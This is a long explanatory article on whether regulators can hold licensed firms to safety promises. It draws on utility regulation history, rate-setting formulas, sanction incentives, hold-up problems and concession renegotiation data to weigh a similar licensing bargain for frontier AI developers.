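# Can regulators enforce promised safety commitments from licensed AI developers?

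## What is a licensing bargain, and why consider one for AI developers?

In a licensing bargain, a firm receives a privilege from government and in return promises investment, service or safety. The privilege may be a guaranteed return, an exclusive right, protection from liability, or permission to sell. American electric companies have worked under such a bargain for more than a century. Each has an exclusive territory and a chance to earn a fair return on what it builds, and must serve every customer there at prices a state commission approves. The same model is now being discussed for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, in the hope that a firm with something valuable to lose will keep its safety promises. The electricity industry is a useful example because the terms of its bargain are public and its record is long.

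### Licenses and other obligations

A license is government permission that a firm needs to carry on an activity, usually with conditions attached. The US *Administrative Procedure Act* defines the term broadly, to include any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter or "other form of permission". Under the Act, licensing includes granting, conditioning, amending, suspending and revoking a license. Whatever the document is called, the important features are that the firm needs the permission and that the agency can attach conditions to it or take it back.

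A firm can also owe a duty without holding a license, and the form of the duty determines who can act when the firm fails to meet it. Suppose a developer ought to test each new model, before selling it, for the ability to help an attacker break into computer systems. If a legislature writes that duty as a general rule, it binds every firm that fits the description, and a firm that skips the test might pay a fine and go on selling. If an agency writes the duty into a license, a breach puts the license at risk. A contract term binds only the parties that signed. A government department that bought the model on condition of testing could sue, or use whatever penalty the contract names, but neither side could change the term alone. If the developer merely announces that it will run the test, it has made a voluntary pledge, which it can withdraw at any time. Outsiders have no license to revoke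 and no contract to sue on, though other law may sometimes apply to a company that advertised something untrue.

In practice these forms overlap. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes a tariff (a schedule of prices and terms that regulators approve) that the utility AEP Ohio obtained in 2025. The tariff requires any data center drawing 25 megawatts or more to sign a twelve-year contract and pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The data center's obligation is contractual, but the utility can require the contract only because regulators approved the tariff, and the utility itself needs the state's permission to sell power.

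### The regulatory compact

US lawyers and regulators call the utilities' bargain the regulatory compact. The American Bar Association's *Climate Change, the Regulatory Compact, and Public Utility Rights* describes its terms. The utility gets an exclusive franchise in a service area and must serve all customers there. It may charge rates that cover its reasonable costs and give investors the opportunity to earn a reasonable return, and an agency oversees those rates. This is still the standard description of what each side gives and gets, although nobody signs such an agreement and the Harvard Environmental Policy Initiative's *There Is No Regulatory Compact* (2024) dismisses the phrase as an industry's rhetorical device.

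Each part makes sense only in light of the others. The exclusive territory rests on the idea of a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Two sets of poles and wires on the same street cost nearly twice as much as one and carry the same electricity. But customers with only one possible supplier cannot switch if it charges too much, so the state controls the price. They also cannot switch if the monopolist finds a remote farm too expensive to connect, so the state imposes a duty to serve. Rose (1996), in *Electric Utility Transition Costs*, derives that duty directly from the utility's revocable privilege to serve an exclusive territory.

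The allowed return exists to attract investors. A power plant takes decades to pay for itself, and few people would finance one without some assurance about the prices it could charge in its thirtieth year. Gifford and Larson, two energy lawyers who defend the compact, add that customers and regulators, in return for paying back the capital, get to limit the firm's profits and direct some of its decisions. The usual definitions leave this out. The power to approve or refuse a new plant gives a regulator a say in how the firm runs its business, which fining the firm afterwards does not.

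Wisconsin puts most of this bargain into one document, an "indeterminate permit" with no expiry date, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Overview of Wisconsin's Public Utility Regulatory System* (2017). The permit authorizes a utility to operate, protects it from competition, and subjects it to state regulation and to termination. The utility must serve everyone who reasonably asks and needs the state commission's permission to stop a service. The commission may still admit a competitor if public convenience and necessity require one, and the city may buy the utility at a price the commission sets.

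### What the firm may charge

To control prices, a commission first works out how much money the utility should collect in a year. The basic formula is:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs are wages, fuel, repairs and other recurring expenses. Depreciation is the part of the original investment that customers pay back each year as the plant wears out. The rate base is the value of the investment on which the regulator lets the utility earn a return, roughly what the plant cost less the depreciation already collected. *Electricity Regulation in the US* (Lazar, 2016), a guide for new regulators, distinguishes depreciation, which is a return *of* capital, from the allowed return, which is a return *on* capital. The full version in *Cost-of-Service Rates Manual* (FERC, 1999), which the federal energy regulator wrote for gas pipelines,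 lists taxes separately and adjusts the rate base in several ways.

Take a utility with operating costs of $1 billion a year and a new plant that cost $10 billion. The commission writes the plant off in equal slices over 40 years and allows a return of 8 percent. In the first year:

$1 billion + ($10 billion ÷ 40) + (8% × $10 billion) = $1 billion + $0.25 billion + $0.8 billion = $2.05 billion

Allowed revenue then falls each year. Customers pay back $250 million of the plant annually, which reduces the rate base by that amount and the return by $20 million. If operating costs hold steady and the utility builds nothing new, allowed revenue is $2.03 billion in the second year, $1.65 billion in the twenty-first and $1.27 billion in the fortieth. Over the 40 years, investors recover their $10 billion and earn another $16.4 billion. But after ten years they have recovered only a quarter of the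 original sum, and the rest depends on what future commissions decide.

The 8 percent is a weighted average of the returns that different investors require. In Lazar's worked example, shareholders supply 45 percent of the capital at a return of 10 percent, long-term lenders supply another 45 percent at 7 percent, and preferred shares and short-term loans make up the remainder, for an average of 8.3 percent. The lenders' rate is on record, but the shareholders' rate has to be estimated, and rival experts dispute it in nearly every rate case. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) puts the current shareholders' rate at around 9.7 percent.

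Utilities get an opportunity to earn the return, as Lazar writes, and that article goes too far when it also describes their profit as guaranteed. The commission sets prices from one year's costs and sales, and if costs then rise or customers buy less, shareholders earn less until the next rate case. Commissions also generally admit an investment to the rate base only if the utility made it prudently and the plant is "used and useful" in providing service. When a commission refuses to let a utility recover a cost from its customers, the refusal is called a disallowance. Several regulated utilities have gone bankrupt because the revenue regulators allowed did not cover what management had committed to spend.

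Under the formula, the utility earns a profit on its rate base but not on operating costs, which customers only reimburse. A new transmission line therefore adds to profit for decades, while a larger maintenance crew adds nothing. According to FERC's manual, a pipeline that has fully recovered its investment, and so has no rate base left, would have no opportunity for profit if the agency did not sometimes permit a modest management fee. Economists have complained since the 1960s that this arrangement encourages utilities to build too much. It also gives them no profit motive to keep a promise to inspect, test or maintain, even in an industry where the state lets firms charge customers for that work.

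### From city franchise to state commission

The bargain began as a contract between a company and a city. Geddes recounts in *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* that electric companies in the 1880s had to run their wires over or under public streets, which most states had by then put under city control, so every company needed a city franchise. Mahoney (2025), in *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, stresses that these franchises were contracts in the ordinary sense. The city granted the right to operate, and the company accepted conditions, which might include maximum prices and minimum standards of service. Some cities issued several overlapping franchises and let the companies compete, while others protected a single firm. In Wisconsin, some franchises expired every few years and others lasted fifty or more.

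The contracts worked less well over time. Companies investing in pipes and wires wanted long franchises, but nobody could foresee how costs or technology would change over decades, so cities and companies kept amending the contracts. Electric plants also came to serve areas larger than a single city. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, explain that early direct-current power lost so much voltage over distance that a plant could serve only its own neighborhood. Alternating current removed that limit, and by 1917 a generating plant of efficient size could supply about a third of the average state's population. Corruption was also a problem, and there are many stories of city officials who threatened to let in a competitor unless the company paid them. In addition, many states allowed cities to cut rates on their own authority once a contract expired.

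States took over utility regulation, beginning with Massachusetts in 1887, though Troesken notes in *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation* that its powers were limited in the nineteenth century. Other states copied the Wisconsin Legislature's *Chapter 499* (1907), which gave the state's railroad commission jurisdiction over public utilities. New York passed a similar law the same year, and Geddes counts twenty-seven more states that had followed by 1914. A commission could revisit prices whenever conditions changed, which was not possible under a fifty-year contract.

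Wisconsin's law at first let a utility choose whether to exchange its city franchise for a state permit, which in most places meant a local monopoly. Ranney, in *Taming the jungle of public utilities*, describes this as trading the chance of large profits for security, and writes that almost all the utilities accepted. The Wisconsin Legislative Council reports that few did, and that the legislature converted all remaining franchises by statute in 1911. The Council's account is more convincing, because the legislature would have had little reason to compel the exchange if nearly every utility had already made it. Even in Wisconsin, which supplied the model for the bargain, the exchange was therefore voluntary for only about four years.

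Elsewhere the industry was keener. In 1910, the utility magnate Samuel Insull argued for accepting the obligations of monopoly to prevent city ownership. Economists have long suspected that the deal favored the companies. Geddes reports a study by Gregg Jarrell which found that, before the commissions were introduced, prices were 45 percent lower in the states that adopted them early than in those that adopted them later. This casts doubt on the idea that the aim was to protect customers from overcharging. Jarrell also associated the change with a rise of 25 percent in average prices and 40 percent in profits.

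Defenders of the commissions can reply that higher prices were needed to attract investment. But Lyon and Wilson, using census data on generating capacity from 1902 to 1937, found that investment fell substantially under the commissions. If commissions had given investors real protection, utilities should have built more. The decline fits the view that the industry had captured its regulators, meaning that it had shaped regulation to serve itself instead of the public, since utilities would then have sold less power at higher prices and needed less capacity. This is a single study of statewide totals, and earlier work had found that states short of generating capacity adopted commissions sooner, which suggests that legislators at least hoped for more building. The result still matters because investment is what the compact was supposed to give the public in return for the privilege.

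### Other privileges, other promises

An electric utility holds several privileges at once. Besides having a territory and an allowed return, it can compel landowners to sell, with compensation. Hempling's *Regulating Public Utility Performance* also lists a limit on liability for negligence among the features of the traditional utility monopoly. Governments can also grant such privileges separately. Mahoney describes how, until the late 1970s, federal agencies licensed US airlines and truckers, allocated their routes and set minimum rates. Those firms had very valuable protection from competition, but no entitlement to any particular profit.

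A government can license a company for safety by granting it permission to operate, without promising it a profit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, licenses civilian reactors to protect public health and safety, according to NARUC's *History of Utility Regulation and Regulatory Agencies*, a primer from the association of state utility regulators. The license doesn't guarantee the owner customers or a return. When a regulated utility owns the reactor, it is party to two bargains, one with a state commission that decides what the plant may earn and one with the federal agency that decides whether it may run.

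Losing some privileges would hurt a firm more than losing others. A firm that loses an exclusive territory can still sell there in competition with rivals, but one that loses permission to sell earns nothing from that product. Protection from liability is worth most to a company whose accidents could bankrupt it, and very little to one that expects never to be held liable.

Promises about safety are also harder to specify than promises about service. Wisconsin's commission requires utilities to report how often the power fails, a number anyone can check. It also sets technical standards for equipment and orders inspections, because ruptured pipes and fallen wires can kill people. Outages happen often enough that counting them measures reliability, but a utility may go years without a fatal accident through good maintenance or luck. A regulator who wants safety therefore has to specify precautions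 and check that the utility takes them.

### Why the model comes up for AI

Three features of frontier AI suggest a comparison with electric utilities. First, the investment is very large. *Governing the Grid* cites projections that US peak electricity demand will grow by 103 to 197 gigawatts by 2030, with data centers of all kinds the biggest single source of growth. Second, few firms are at the frontier, so an agency could plausibly know each of them well. Third, the market may not reward safety work. Customers pay for what a model can do, while much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who never bought it, and a developer that takes three extra months to test a model may fall behind a rival that does not. The utility compact is a response to monopoly, whereas the case for a similar bargain with AI developers rests mainly on harm to third parties and on how little outsiders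 can see of what a model might do.

Unlike utilities, the main AI developers compete with one another, set their own prices, and have no exclusive territory or duty to serve. No country is known to guarantee a frontier developer's returns. A government that wanted their promises would have to offer something else, such as permission to sell or protection from liability, and current proposals have to be judged on what they offer. A utility commission that orders more inspections can also add the cost to the bills of customers who have no other supplier. An AI developer under the same order would have to pay out of its own margin or raise its prices, and its customers could leave.

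## How is a licensed firm held to its promises, and why does the hold weaken?

A regulator can revoke a firm's license, but if that were its only power, it would have to overlook most breaches. Shutting down a power company over a late report, for example, would be disproportionate. Licensing laws and contracts therefore usually provide a range of sanctions, from demanding accounts to ending the business. How much a firm fears these sanctions depends on what it expects the regulator to do years later, when the plant has been built and customers rely on it.

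### The ladder of sanctions

In 1969, Oakland, California, put many of these sanctions into an ordinance on cable television, a business that needed a city franchise. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) lists the terms. The mildest required the company to give the city a full financial statement every year and let city staff inspect its records and property. These duties don't punish anyone, but they make the regulator more likely to notice a broken promise, which it must do before it can use any of the heavier sanctions.

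The next step is disallowance, which works only against firms whose prices a regulator sets. A commission might, for example, refuse to let a utility bill customers for the hurried replacement of a pipeline it had let corrode. State commissions used this power in the 1980s against utilities whose nuclear plants had run far over budget. It works less well against neglect, because when a utility saves money by skipping an inspection, there is no cost for the commission to disallow until something breaks.

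Regulators can fine either kind of firm. Oakland set its fine in advance, at $750 for each day the cable company ran past its three-year construction deadline, because the harm from delay would have been hard to calculate. The company also had to maintain a $100,000 surety bond, a third party's guarantee to pay if the company defaults. A fine is easy to impose because it leaves the service running, but a firm may treat it as a cost of doing business.

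A regulator can also change the terms of the license, for example by requiring monthly inspections or barring the firm from taking new customers until it has repaired a fault. These conditions can cost the firm far more than a fine, and they deal with the problem directly. But the firm will often have a legal right to resist them. After Britain privatized its national telephone company, British Telecom, a license amendment that the company opposed had to go through several agencies (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994, *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*).

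Temporary control is one of the most severe sanctions. A government or court appoints someone else to run the firm until it recovers or finds a buyer. Customers keep their service while the owners lose control, but the state has to find people who can run the firm. The most severe sanction is revocation. Oakland could terminate the cable franchise after thirty days' notice and a public hearing, and it could buy the system for what it would cost to rebuild. The right to buy was important because a company that lost its franchise would still own the cables, and a successor without them would have to build a new system.

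### When keeping a promise pays

A firm that cares only about money will keep a promise if

C ≤ p(F + rV)

where C is what the firm saves by breaking the promise, p is the chance that the regulator finds out, F is the fine, r is the chance that a firm once caught loses its privilege, and V is what the privilege is worth to it. The left side is the gain from a breach and the right side is the average loss.

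Suppose a firm could save $500 million by skipping safety work it had promised. It puts the chance of detection at 40 percent, expects a fine of $300 million if caught, and values its license at $2 billion. It will do the work only if

$500 million ≤ 0.4 × ($300 million + r × $2 billion)

$500 million ≤ $120 million + r × $800 million

r ≥ $380 million ÷ $800 million = 0.475

So the firm complies only if it thinks the chance of revocation is at least 47.5 percent, which is a lot to expect of a regulator. Without the threat of revocation, the fine would have to be $1.25 billion to make the firm comply.

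Better detection lets the regulator secure compliance with a much weaker threat of revocation. If the regulator had an 80 percent chance of discovering the breach, the firm would comply as long as it saw a 16 percent risk of losing the license. If the chance of discovery fell below about 22 percent, even certain revocation would not make it comply. An agency may therefore get more compliance by hiring more inspectors than by persuading the legislature to write harsher penalties.

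Milder sanctions can also replace revocation if the firm is sure the regulator will impose them. At the threshold in the example, the firm expects to lose 47.5 percent of $2 billion, or $950 million, on top of the fine. New license conditions certain to cost it $950 million would deter it equally well. The firm might find that threat easier to believe, because the regulator could carry it out without shutting anything down.

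The condition also explains why a government might grant a valuable privilege to get a firm to keep a promise. V is how much more the firm earns with the privilege than it could without it, so an exclusive territory or a generous return gives the firm more to lose. At the example's odds of detection, a license worth less than $950 million could not make the firm comply even if every detected breach led to revocation.

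In practice, a firm caught breaking a commitment may have to do the skipped work anyway, which reduces its gain from the breach, and its reputation may suffer. But a manager who will have left before anyone discovers the breach may care little about the license, and no government can collect a fine larger than the firm can pay.

Of these quantities, r is the hardest for a government to control, because it is the firm's guess about what officials will do later. A statute can permit revocation, but after a breach the regulator may choose not to use that power, which is called forbearance. It may fear cutting off customers who have no other supplier, or capture may have made it sympathetic to the industry. A firm that expects forbearance will estimate r to be close to zero, whatever the statute permits.

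### When the government breaks the bargain

The firm also has reason to worry about what officials will do later. Much of what a utility spends is a sunk cost, money it cannot recover by selling the asset or using it elsewhere. Once one side has made such an investment, the other can demand better terms, a tactic economists call hold-up.

Suppose a power plant costs $10 billion to build and would fetch only $1 billion as scrap. At the prices the government has promised, it would earn $11 billion over its life, after running costs and in today's money. Its electricity is worth $15 billion to customers on the same basis. Once the plant is built, the government could cut prices so that the plant earns only $4 billion. The owner would still run it, because scrapping it would bring in only $1 billion.

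| Outcome | Investor's gain | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the plant | 0 | 0 |
| The government keeps its promise | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| The government cuts prices | –$6 billion | $11 billion |

Once the project is built, a government that cares only about its present customers does best by cutting prices. An investor who expects this will not build, so neither side gains anything, although both would have gained if the government could bind itself not to cut prices. If the investor puts the chance of a cut at q, its expected gain in billions is 1 – 7q, so a chance above one in seven is enough to stop the project.

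Investors often build anyway and charge for the risk. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch 2004), a World Bank study of Latin America and the Caribbean, reports that regulatory risk can add two to six percentage points to the cost of capital. Five extra points would require prices about 20 percent higher. Customers therefore pay for the risk that their government will break a promise, even if it never does. The higher prices may also make a later price cut more popular, so the premium can increase the risk it is meant to cover.

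Guasch's typical cases are a mayor who cuts water prices while running for re-election and a new administration that refuses the increases its predecessor agreed to. Spiller (2008), in *An Institutional Theory of Public Contracts*, cites a more open example from Venezuela. A 2007 decree there moved private oil ventures into state-controlled companies after investors had spent billions of dollars and the oil price had risen.

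Spiller's more troubling example is a water concession that the Argentine province of Tucumán granted in 1995 and terminated two years later. (A concession is a contract that gives a private firm the right to run a public service for a fixed period.) According to Spiller, who draws on an arbitration panel's findings, the province tried to force a price cut that its own rules did not allow, using regulatory decisions, legislation, decrees, press releases and letters from an ombudsman. Spiller adds that a fine for poor quality, or a refusal to raise prices, may look like ordinary supervision when its purpose is to take the firm's money. Even an investor that intends to keep every promise therefore has reason to fear a regulator's sanctions.

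### When the firm breaks the bargain

A firm can also hold up a government. Suppose a city wants a cable network that costs $100 million to build. An honest bidder asks for $105 million, but a rival offers $80 million and wins. The city pays in stages, so halfway through the work the winner has spent $50 million and received $40 million. It then says it cannot finish without another $30 million.

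The threat to stop is believable because the firm would lose another $10 million by finishing at the agreed price. Replacing the firm would mean a lawsuit, a delay and a second tender, which together would cost the city $45 million more than it still owes under the contract. So the city pays the $30 million. The network costs it $110 million in total, $5 million more than the honest bid, and the firm that broke its word makes a $10 million profit.

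A performance bond, which the firm forfeits if it abandons the work, can change this result. With a bond of $15 million, stopping would cost the firm more than the $10 million it would lose by finishing, so the city could refuse the request. Guasch recommends bonds of significant value for this reason. He also wants governments to commit to holding operators to their bids, even if some walk away. He argues that if bidders expect concessions later, an auction will tend to select the firm best at renegotiating, which may not be the one that can do the work most cheaply.

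### Contracts that cannot list everything

A better contract might seem to prevent both kinds of hold-up. *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) traces the modern debate to the economist Harold Demsetz, who asked in 1968 why governments regulated monopolies when they could auction the right to serve a town to the firm that offered the lowest price. If enough firms competed, the winner would have to promise a competitive price, and the town would not need a commission to set one.

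Goldberg (1976), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts*, replied that regulation is itself a kind of long-term contract between a firm and the customers whom the regulator represents. The old city franchises showed that no one writing such a contract can foresee decades of change. The contract therefore has to set out how the parties will settle new questions, including who may ask for a new price, which accounts the firm must disclose, and who decides disputes. These are the tasks of a regulatory commission, so a city that replaced its commission with a contract would soon have to rebuild much of it.

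Goldberg concluded that economists had overstated their case against regulation, because many of its problems come from the kind of service involved and would appear under any arrangement. In this view, even rules that keep out competitors, which economists usually condemn, can be sensible because they may give an investor enough confidence in future sales to build.

A city could instead sign short contracts and reopen the bidding every few years, so that neither side has to forecast much. Williamson objects that bidders are no longer equal the second time, because the existing company owns the network and its staff know how to run it. A rival would have to buy the company's assets, and the two would dispute their value. Bidding works better when the winner's equipment is easy to move or resell, as with trucks or small aircraft. A city can then replace one operator with another at little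 cost, which also makes revocation a believable threat.

Williamson describes regulation as "a highly incomplete form of long-term contracting". The firm is assured a fair return, and in exchange it accepts adjustments as circumstances change, without the bargaining that two independent companies would need each time. But a firm with an assured return has less reason to control its costs. Whether regulation is worth having depends on how much adjustment the service will need.

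### What happened in Oakland

Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, used Oakland's cable franchise to test these arguments and answer economists who wanted cities to auction such franchises and leave the rest to the market.

In April 1970 the city asked five applicants to bid a monthly price for a basic service with twelve television channels and FM radio. It left the content and price of a second tier of programs for later. Focus Cable, a local company, bid $1.70. The next lowest bid was $3.48, and TelePrompTer, one of the largest cable operators in the country, bid $5.95. By then Focus had lost the partner whose experience had qualified it to bid. TelePrompTer offered to finance the project at Focus's price and obtained the right to 80 percent of Focus's shares for $8,000. Focus won the franchise that November.

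The following March, Focus asked to charge $4.45 for the second tier, and the city agreed the next day. By then no other company was competing for the business. The auction had set the price of only the first tier, but in November 1974 all but 770 of the system's 11,131 subscribers took both, at $6.15 a month.

Meanwhile, construction fell behind and fewer households signed up than Focus had expected. The company had first estimated the cost at $11.8 million. It now estimated $21.4 million, while the city's staff estimated $18.7 million. Focus asked for more time, smaller penalties and a simpler network.

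City staff considered insisting on the original terms, but expected lawsuits and persistent complaints about service. They thought a new operator would offer less than Focus was still offering, and they rejected public ownership on financial and philosophical grounds. The city therefore renegotiated, and in 1974 it extended the deadline and let Focus activate only one of the two promised cables. The monthly charge for an extra outlet on the basic service rose from 34 cents to $1.70. The city got a slightly higher annual fee, but it also cut the daily fine to $250 and stopped counting days early, so Focus paid $36,000 in fines. Williamson estimates that the original penalty would have been at least twenty times as large and might have bankrupted the company.

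The city could have terminated the franchise or bought the system, but it imposed only a reduced fine. The $100,000 bond was less than 1 percent of the first cost estimate, far too small to make the company prefer finishing on the old terms. Williamson adds that officials would have gained nothing personally by replacing Focus, would have had to admit a mistake, and did not know enough about cable to supervise a change of operator. He thought the evidence suggested that Focus had bid low on purpose, but he could not establish it.

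Williamson acknowledged that Oakland had more trouble than most cities, and later research on cable was more favorable. Crocker and Masten report that Robin Prager's study of 92 Massachusetts communities found construction times, service quality and price increases generally reasonable. Mark Zupan studied 66 cable systems and found that operators seldom went back on their agreements, which he credited partly to their concern for reputation and to penalty clauses. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* reports that London Underground put its power network out to tender for thirty years without meeting Oakland's problems.

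The same review also includes less reassuring figures. In a national survey by Prager, more than a fifth of communities reported serious disputes, delays, poor quality or other problems. Zupan found that only seven of 3,516 communities had declined to renew with the existing company. That renewal rate of 99.8 percent suggests that cable companies had little reason to fear losing a franchise, although some of the communities that renewed were surely satisfied. As Crocker and Masten point out, these studies did not compare franchises with regulation of the same service, so they do not show which works better. Oakland is still good evidence of how a city can lose its hold on a firm, but not of how often that happens.

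### How often the terms change

Guasch's study uses a much larger sample of more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. He counted a change as a renegotiation only if it was significant and the contract had not provided for it, which excludes scheduled price reviews.

By that measure, governments and operators renegotiated 30 percent of the concessions. Without telecommunications, where most governments sold the companies outright, the share was 41.5 percent. It was 74 percent in water and sanitation, 55 percent in transport and 10 percent in electricity. Guasch attributes the low rates in energy and telecommunications partly to competition. An operator that threatens to leave has less bargaining power if other firms can supply the service.

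These contracts were supposed to last 15 to 30 years, but renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years after the award, and in water after only 1.6 years. Operators alone asked for the change in 61 percent of cases, governments alone in 26 percent, and both in 13 percent. The results mostly favored the operators. Prices rose in 62 percent of renegotiated contracts and fell in 19 percent, and in 69 percent the operator got more time to make promised investments.

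Some kinds of contract held up much better than others:

| Feature of the concession | Share renegotiated | Alternative | Share renegotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory agency in place | 17% | No agency | 61% |
| Performance targets | 18% | Required investments | 70% |
| Won by highest payment to the government | 11% | Won by lowest price to customers | 60% |
| Prices follow the firm's costs | 13% | Price cap | 42% |

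The difference with a regulator in place is striking, but these are simple comparisons, and countries that set up an agency first may also have had better courts or easier projects. The figures for price caps have a more direct explanation. A price cap fixes the most a firm may charge for several years, whatever its costs, so an operator whose costs rise has to absorb the loss or ask for relief. Operators alone made 83 percent of the requests under price caps, compared with 26 percent where prices followed costs.

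Guasch considers this much renegotiation excessive and suspects opportunism, mostly by operators but also by governments. Spiller, who gives the share as 42 percent, is less surprised, because on his view a high rate partly reflects the scrutiny that public contracts attract. Private companies often adjust a contract informally when circumstances change. An official who did the same could face accusations of corruption from political rivals, so similar changes to a public contract need a formal amendment.

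Spiller's argument explains why the changes were formal, but not why they came so soon or so often favored the operator. Some followed real shocks, such as the collapse of Mexico's currency in 1994, which hurt companies that had borrowed in dollars and collected revenue in pesos. But if unforeseen events were the main cause, requests should be spread more evenly over contracts lasting decades. Guasch found that 85 percent of renegotiations happened within four years. That pattern is closer to the cable example, in which a firm bids low and asks for help once it is hard to replace.

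### Restraining the regulator

One response to governments forgiving firms too easily is to give regulators stronger powers and fewer procedures to follow, but the record of hold-up by governments is a reason for caution. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, examined private telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many different regulatory procedures could produce satisfactory results, as long as something kept officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, companies did not make long-term investments.

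Crocker and Masten summarize Levy and Spiller's three restraints: the law must limit what a regulator may decide, something must stop the government from simply changing that law, and a court or similar body must be able to enforce both limits. Where a country lacked these restraints, a detailed license that courts would uphold as a contract could sometimes take their place. Where the restraints were weakest, public ownership might be the only workable choice. *The Institutions of Regulation* concludes that the details of pricing rules matter mainly after a country has these restraints.

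Arbitrary punishment also weakens the incentive to keep a promise. Let e be the chance that the government punishes a firm that has complied, with the same fine and the same risk to its license. The firm then faces some danger either way, and the condition for compliance becomes

C ≤ (p – e)(F + rV)

In the earlier example, the firm complied if it saw at least a 47.5 percent chance of revocation after a proven breach. If it also faced a 10 percent chance of being punished without a breach, that threshold would rise to about 68 percent. If honest and dishonest firms were equally likely to be punished, no penalty would deter breaches. Courts and hearings that protect firms from wrongful punishment can therefore improve deterrence, as long as they do not make real breaches too hard to punish.

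Protections that stop officials from easily changing the rules also make the rules difficult to improve. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, a World Bank summary of the five-country research, describes a tension between committing to stable rules and responding to new circumstances. Some countries can give regulators wide discretion and rely on other institutions to prevent abuse. Levy and Spiller found that others may have to accept inflexible rules to attract any investment. This inflexibility is a serious drawback for a safety license, because a regulator may learn of a danger only after issuing the license. If it then needs the firm's consent to add a condition, the firm can refuse or ask for something in return.

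Britain tried to let British Telecom's pricing rules change without letting one official change them alone. The party in power usually controls Parliament, and no written constitution stops it from passing a law that takes a utility's profits. But British courts have a strong tradition of upholding contracts, so the government put the pricing rules into a license that the courts would enforce. The telecommunications regulator could propose changes. If the company objected, other bodies, including the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, took part in the decision, and by convention a minister would not impose a change that the regulator had not recommended.

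Investment in British telecommunications rose sharply after privatization, and the regulator gradually tightened British Telecom's price cap over the following decade. Spiller and Vogelsang give the license much of the credit, but they acknowledge another explanation. The Conservatives, who had privatized the company, kept winning elections, so no hostile government had tested the arrangement by the time their study came out in 1994.

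## Do governments keep their side when costs overrun?

By 1994, British Telecom's license had not yet faced a hostile government, but American electric utilities had already been through a harder test. In the 1970s and 1980s, many of them built nuclear plants that cost several times the first estimate, and state commissions had to decide who would pay. A commission that charged customers the full cost would excuse any mismanagement by the utility, but one that refused might be either penalizing bad management or committing hold-up.

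### What customers have to pay for

Utilities had planned these plants when demand for electricity was growing fast. By the time they finished or abandoned them, growth had slowed and construction costs had soared. *The Prudent Investment Test in the 1980s* (Burns, Poling and colleagues, 1985), a study for state regulators, reports that unfinished construction grew from 8 percent of the net value of private utilities' electric plant in 1967 to 36 percent in 1983. By then, the average company stood to lose far more if a commission kept a large project out of the rate base.

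Commissions relied mainly on two tests. Under one, the prudence test, they judged whether a utility's decision was reasonable given what it knew, or could have known, at the time. Massachusetts regulators used the idea as early as 1914, but it became common only when the big construction projects went wrong. Burns and colleagues count 42 commission cases that made significant use of it from 1974 to 1983, compared with nine in the previous thirty years.

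They recommend that a commission presume the utility acted prudently unless a challenger produces solid evidence to the contrary. The commission should then judge the decision by the facts at the time, not by how things turned out. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1972 based on a sound forecast acted prudently even if demand later collapsed. But continuing a project is also a decision, and several commissions held that a utility could act imprudently by failing to cancel a project it had been right to begin.

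The "used and useful" test is based on the result instead. A utility may earn a return on a plant that is running and that customers need. On a strict reading, it recovers nothing for a plant it cancelled, even if the original decision was sensible.

The test that favors the utility depends on what went wrong. A plant that ran far over budget but now produces power is in use, so the used-and-useful test alone may let the utility recover the full cost, and customers have to argue that the spending was imprudent to avoid paying. When a utility cancels a plant, it usually argues that its spending was prudent. Burns and colleagues found that most commissions then let the utility recover most or all of that spending.

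The choice of rule also affects whether a utility abandons a bad project in time. Suppose it has spent $5 billion on a plant that would be worth $8 billion to customers, and finishing it would cost another $10 billion. The utility should stop, because finishing would cost more than the plant would be worth. If the commission considers all the spending prudent, the owner's position is as follows.

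| What the utility may recover | Owner's result if it stops | Owner's result if it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| All prudent spending, whether or not the plant runs | 0 | 0 |
| All prudent spending, but only if the plant runs | –$5 billion | 0 |
| Only what the running plant is worth | –$5 billion | –$7 billion |

Under the first rule, the owner has no reason to stop. If the allowed return is higher than its actual cost of capital, it earns more by finishing, because the rate base will be $15 billion instead of $5 billion. The second rule is worse in this respect because it rewards the owner for completing a plant that nobody should complete. Only the third rule gives the owner a reason to stop, but it also makes the owner bear the whole loss from a decision that may have been sensible at the time. Investors would want a much higher return to accept that risk.

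Strict rules can also ruin a company. New Hampshire forbade utilities to charge customers for plants still under construction, and in January 1988 the state's largest utility went bankrupt while waiting for permission to run its Seabrook reactor. Burns and colleagues had warned three years earlier that if regulators regularly and strictly disallowed costs, utilities might go bankrupt or build as little as they could. They saw the prudence test as a way to divide the loss. They found that many regulators made utilities pay only for decisions that were unreasonable at the time, not for risks that affected the whole industry.

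### Penalty or broken promise?

By the end of the 1980s, disallowances had become very large. In *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, Lyon and Mayo (2005) studied about $19 billion of them on 37 generating units, an average of more than $500 million per unit. They asked whether regulators were exploiting investments that utilities could not withdraw or punishing companies for managing projects badly.

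The test relies on how utilities that had lost nothing reacted. Suppose a commission disallows $500 million of one company's costs simply because the plant is already built and customers want lower bills. Every other utility in the state then has reason to expect the same treatment and should invest less. If the commission was instead penalizing that company's mistakes, a well-run neighbor has little to fear and should keep building as before.

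Lyon and Mayo followed utilities' investment from 1970 to 1991, including companies whose costs a commission had disallowed and others under the same commission. Most of the others did not cut their investment after the disallowance, but those building nuclear plants did. They conclude that there is little evidence of opportunism by regulators, who mostly wanted to punish specific, poorly managed companies.

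If that is right, most of these disallowances enforced the compact. It promised utilities only their reasonable costs, so a commission that refuses to cover unreasonable ones has kept its word. The result also suggests that large penalties need not deter investment if firms can tell what the regulator is penalizing and know they have not done it.

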